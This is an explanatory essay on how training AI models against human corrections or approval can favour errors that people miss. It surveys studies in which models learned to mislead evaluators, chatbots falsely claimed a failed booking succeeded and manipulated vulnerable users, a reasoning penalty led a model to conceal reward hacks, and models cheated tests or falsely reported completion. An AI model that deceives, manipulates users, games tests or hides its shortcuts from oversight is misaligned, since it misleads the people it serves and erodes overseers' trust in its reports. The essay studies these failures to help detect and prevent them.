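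When two models disagree, at least one is unsure or wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Disagreement is therefore more useful for choosing which drafts a person should check first than for producing labels. Agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct if both models learned the same mistake. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute warn that shared data and training methods may make AI errors more correlated than human ones.

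### How small a trusted sample can be

When one of these methods fails, the model's answers may still be consistent and confident. To detect the failure, developers need a *trusted sample*, a set of examples whose labels have been confirmed, for instance by a laboratory test. They can use it to decide when to stop training, to choose the best method and to check whether the model has learned to label examples by their politics instead of their truth.

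A small sample is enough to detect large failures. When label accuracy fell from 75% to 46% in Shrivastava and colleagues' attempt to reproduce ICM, the number of correct labels in 25 trusted examples would have dropped from about 19 to about 12, which is usually noticeable. But 25 examples can't distinguish 77% accuracy from 78%, and if an error affects only 1% of cases, a random sample of 25 will miss it 78% of the time.

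*AgentSSL* (2026) reports that developers with 25 or fewer correct labels could pick a good machine-learning program much more reliably than with criteria that use no labels. Labelling randomly chosen examples worked very well. But in one test on medical images, two selection methods found the best program with fewer than 25 labels, then switched to one with 30% worse accuracy after 40. The labels were used only to choose between finished programs, and training a model may take many more.

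Researchers can also combine trusted labels with weak ones. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on weak labels, then used correct labels to fit a simple classifier to the models' internal features. The classifier reached 78% accuracy, compared with 72% without the fine-tuning and 82% for models fine-tuned on correct labels alone.

For some tasks nobody can confirm even 25 labels, because human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is true of parts of AI safety research. One option is to train on easier questions that people can answer and hope the model applies what it learned to the hard ones. Canavan and colleagues tried this by training a classifier on simple comparisons of numbers and using it to detect malicious computer commands. The classifier ranked a malicious sequence above a safe one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and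 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, models trained on correct solutions to easy puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without that training, and sometimes slightly worse.

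## What a model learns when it is rewarded for not being corrected

Developers who can't confirm even 25 labels can still count how often people correct a model's drafts. If they train the model to reduce that count, then, as with edit costs, a draft with an error that nobody notices earns the same reward as a draft without errors.

### Fewer corrections, more errors

Suppose a model can write clinical notes in two styles. In the plain style, 10% of notes contain an error, and doctors notice 90% of the errors. In the polished style, 20% of notes contain an error, but the text reads so smoothly that doctors notice only 30% of them.

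| Style | Notes with an error | Errors noticed | Corrections per note | Errors left per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Polished | 20% | 30% | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The polished style draws a third fewer corrections, so a model trained to minimise corrections will move towards it, even though that style leaves 14 times as many errors in the finished notes.

How far the model shifts toward the polished style depends on $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best policy multiplies each style's starting probability by $e^{-c/\beta}$, where $c$ is the average number of corrections per note, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If both styles start out equally likely and the polished style gets 0.03 fewer corrections per note, the model uses it for 95% of notes when $\beta = 0.01$ and 57% when $\beta = 0.1$. A larger penalty limits the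 damage, but it equally limits what the model can learn from good corrections.

Needless corrections also distort training. A third style might always be right but follow a new guideline that many doctors haven't read, so doctors "correct" 10% of its notes. This style draws 0.10 corrections per note, the most of the three, so training moves the model away from the only style without errors.

The same problem affects any method that treats the absence of a correction as success. Examples include training a model to reduce how much users edit its output, and RLIF, which penalises a robot when a human takes over. Imitation is less affected because it copies unnoticed errors at the rate they occur and doesn't favour them over noticed ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common,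 which could help developers detect a shift towards unnoticed errors.

### Models that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The reward was an automatic stand-in for human approval. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

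Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were right. The table shows how often evaluators approved outputs that were wrong.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Model of how people judge such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
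| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Each programming problem came with about 34 tests, but the reward depended on only the two easiest, because a pilot study had found that people usually write two or three simple tests. After training, some wrong programs passed every test that an evaluator wrote. Their code was also harder to read, which made the faults harder to find by inspection. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on programs written before training, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

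The results for story questions are in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model received only the beginning of each story. By GPT-4o's assessment, this was too little to answer 86% to 88% of the questions, so the model couldn't learn to answer most of them correctly. The reward model received none of the story, so its scores couldn't reflect whether an answer was correct.

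Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the reward based on chatbot preferences. They supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text wasn't the only reason for the original result.

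The critics reran only this setting and didn't repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, the software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. But another version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, says they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect in that task, so the programming result is the stronger evidence.

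The same version includes a reply from the original researchers. They had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate supervisors who don't have time to check a long document, and they point out that training software commonly cuts off long inputs. This is a weak defence of a paper that presented its set-up as standard practice. But the two results are consistent. A model can get more reward by being right if the reward distinguishes right answers from wrong ones; otherwise it can gain only by sounding right. So although the faulty set-up represents ordinary training poorly, it is fairly close to learning from people who lack the facts.

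One way to address this problem is to base the reward on something other than the evaluator's impression. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. Developers can do this only if they know the right answers. If they don't, they can at least give the reward model information that the corrector didn't have, such as a recording of the consultation.

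### Feedback given before the consequences

Users can be easier to mislead than paid evaluators because they often rate an answer before they see its results. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, then repeatedly collected ratings of the updated model's answers and trained it again.

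In one test, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error the users couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea.

In another test, users discussed personal problems, and only some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from how they described themselves and behaved properly with everyone else. The harmful responses are hard to find by checking conversations at random. A sample of 100 conversations would include about two with these users on average, and would have a 13% chance of including none.

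The researchers tried mixing in ordinary safety training, which barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. They also used another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This worked somewhat better, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead, as one would expect from the example of the two styles, because a filter removes only what it detects.

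Language models played all the users, and the researchers decided in advance what the vulnerable ones would reward. The experiments therefore show what can happen with such users, not how common they are. Chandna and colleagues, one of whom also worked on this study, accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for feedback after the user has seen the outcome. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after talking to the chatbot, $s$ the facts, and $U(s,z)$ how well things turn out if the user acts on $z$. Immediate and delayed feedback then correspond to

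$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}[U(s,z)] \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)].$$

The first expression takes the facts from $b(z)$, the user's beliefs, which the chatbot can change by describing a product too favourably. The second takes them from $P$, a separate model of the world that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can gain only by helping the user make a better decision. This holds even if $P$ is inaccurate, because the chatbot can't influence $P$.

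The researchers tested this with a shopping chatbot. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, one who bought a product without a required feature scored −1, and one who bought a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on the price. When the evaluator gave feedback immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the average score fell below zero. In one case the chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the evaluator saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving feedback, satisfaction and the average score both rose, and the chatbot admitted that no television on offer had 8K. Language models acted as customers and evaluators during training, but the method also improved both measures in a study with human users.

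This is the best evidence for any of the replies considered here, though it comes from a setting where people discover mistakes quickly. A customer can check a television's resolution the day it arrives, but a patient whose note lists the wrong dose of aspirin may have a heart attack years later, or never, and people might never connect it with the note.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training against visible faults can also hide them in a model's reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this text. A shortcut, often called a reward hack, earns the reward without doing the task as intended.

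This run was small and not part of any released model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

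If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to their signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. The 61% drop in wording therefore greatly overstates the change in how many shortcuts the model disclosed, and it doesn't show that the total rose.

This run resembles training to avoid corrections because both penalise only visible faults. But a doctor corrects the note itself, where a wrong dose remains for anyone who checks. In this run, the penalty applied to the reasoning, which was only evidence of the fault, so the model could remove the evidence without changing its solution. The penalty also supplied no better text, so in this respect the run was closer to training on edit costs than to imitating corrected outputs. Dragan and Popa give the result as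 an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### When uncorrected drafts become references

Unnoticed errors can also pass from one model to the next. When a user leaves a draft unchanged, Misra and colleagues call it an "empty edit" and store the draft as its own corrected output. If developers then train a new model to imitate that output, the old model's text becomes the new model's reference output, whether or not anyone checked it.

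Suppose 5% of drafts contain an obvious error, which people fix 90% of the time, and another 5% contain a subtle error, which they fix 10% of the time. Each new model imitates the corrected outputs perfectly and writes the next round of drafts.

| Round | Drafts with an obvious error | Drafts with a subtle error | Corrections per 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.9 |
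| 3 | 0.05% | 4.05% | 0.45 |

By the third round, corrections have fallen by 91% but errors by only 59%, so counting corrections overestimates how much the model has improved. Nearly all the remaining errors are subtle.

Subtle errors can also become more common with training. If each round introduces new errors of each kind in 1% of outputs, obvious errors settle at about 1.1%, because people remove them almost as fast as they appear, while subtle errors rise from 5% towards 10%. Both figures will be higher if people read less carefully as obvious errors become rare, which research on inspection suggests they do.

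Developers may not discover that a model has learned to repeat errors people missed if they also use corrected outputs as references for testing. When a reference still contains such an error, the model scores higher for repeating it than for getting the answer right. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar risk in research, where AI agents may eventually design the measures that later work tries to improve. A flaw in such a measure would affect all the work that relies on it.

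### Audits and planted errors

One way to break the loop is to audit a random sample of finished outputs much more thoroughly than correctors can. Suppose a hospital rechecks 2% of notes against recordings of the consultations, and the auditors find every remaining error. Training would still favour the polished style if an error found in an audit counted the same as an ordinary correction, because audits are rare. To reverse the preference, each audited error must count $w$ times as much, where

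$$0.09 + 0.02\,w \times 0.01 < 0.06 + 0.02\,w \times 0.14.$$

This requires $w$ to be at least about 12, or about 23 if auditors find only half the remaining errors. Such rare, heavy penalties make training less stable, so audits may be more useful for choosing between finished models. Fifty audits of each style would find about seven missed errors in the polished notes and usually no more than one in the plain notes.

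None of this works if the auditors overlook the same errors as the correctors. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their models' outputs can be misled in the same way. Auditors therefore need better evidence or much more time than the correctors had. None of the experiments described so far included such audits. Rewarding true correctness comes closest, since it amounts to a perfect audit of every output.

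The hospital can estimate how many errors doctors miss by planting known errors in the drafts. Suppose it plants 100 in drafts written in the polished style, and doctors catch 30. If doctors also correct 60 genuine errors per 1,000 notes, the estimated number of genuine errors per 1,000 notes is 60 / 0.3 = 200. If doctors catch 90% of planted errors in the plain style and correct 90 genuine errors per 1,000 notes, the estimate is 90 / 0.9 = 100, so the hospital can tell that the plain style is better. With only 100 planted errors, the estimate of 200 is rough, and the true number could plausibly be from about 150 to 290. The hospital also has to remove any planted errors that doctors miss before anyone uses the notes.

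In Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians missed two thirds of the faulty replies, which shows that planted errors can expose a serious problem. But the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble genuine ones. If the hospital plants obvious errors and doctors catch 90% of them, it will estimate just 67 genuine errors per 1,000 polished notes and pick the worse style. Errors that survive training may be particularly hard to imitate. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had scored 99.3% (guessing would score 50%) at recognising flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the errors of Wen and colleagues' own model, which nobody had planted, the detector did little better than guessing. This tested software instead of people, but it is a reason not to assume that a method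 that works on planted errors will also work on genuine ones.

Researchers can also plant a flaw in the model itself. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits biases in reward models and conceals that it does so (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). The model recreates one that four teams investigated in an earlier exercise. Because the developers know the hidden objective, they can check whether an audit finds it.

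### Undetected errors in AI safety research

Bowkis and colleagues argue that unnoticed errors could be most dangerous in AI safety research. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next, more capable model is safe to use. The research leads to an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work:

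1. Researchers can't safely put an advanced model in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does. They have to rely on indirect tests and judge how much those tests prove.
2. Human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, so agents trained on human approval will make systematic errors.
3. Because training favours work that reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that reviewers miss.
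4. In most fields, later results expose such errors. Physicists long believed that light travels through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to give it up. In safety research, the error may come to light only after people have deployed a dangerous model.

The first and last steps are hard to dispute for models that could cause irreversible harm. TASTE provides some evidence for the second step. It found that experienced researchers initially agreed on which proposals they preferred only slightly more often than chance, which shows that their judgement is unreliable but not that they share a bias.

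The third step has the most experimental support, though none of it is from safety research. Wen and colleagues used human evaluators for a programming task, Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and Google's result concerns what a model disclosed. Even if the step increases the share of errors that are hard to find, it may not increase their number. In the table of training rounds, subtle errors went from half of all errors to nearly all of them, while their rate fell from 5% to about 4%. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that AI research could contain more errors after review than human research does, and nobody has measured whether it does.

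They cite developers' own tests as a sign of current problems. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing such a task in 29% of attempts. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) has since covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good news about cheating that evaluators can recognise. But as the two note-writing styles show, evaluators may notice fewer faults even when there are just as many hidden ones.

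The argument also applies when every individual study is sound. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of failing to detect that a model is unsafe. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss the problem about 0.1% of the time. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and none can detect the problem if that theory is wrong. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten miss the problem is about 10%, a hundred times higher.

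Bowkis and colleagues propose testing the review process with planted errors. One team would have an agent hide errors in research papers, and another would look for them with AI assistance. They also suggest having agents work on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so that the researchers know the answers but the agents don't. The second test provides a delayed outcome without the risk of deploying an unsafe model. But it can cover only questions that people have settled, and the hardest judgements about safety may not be among them.
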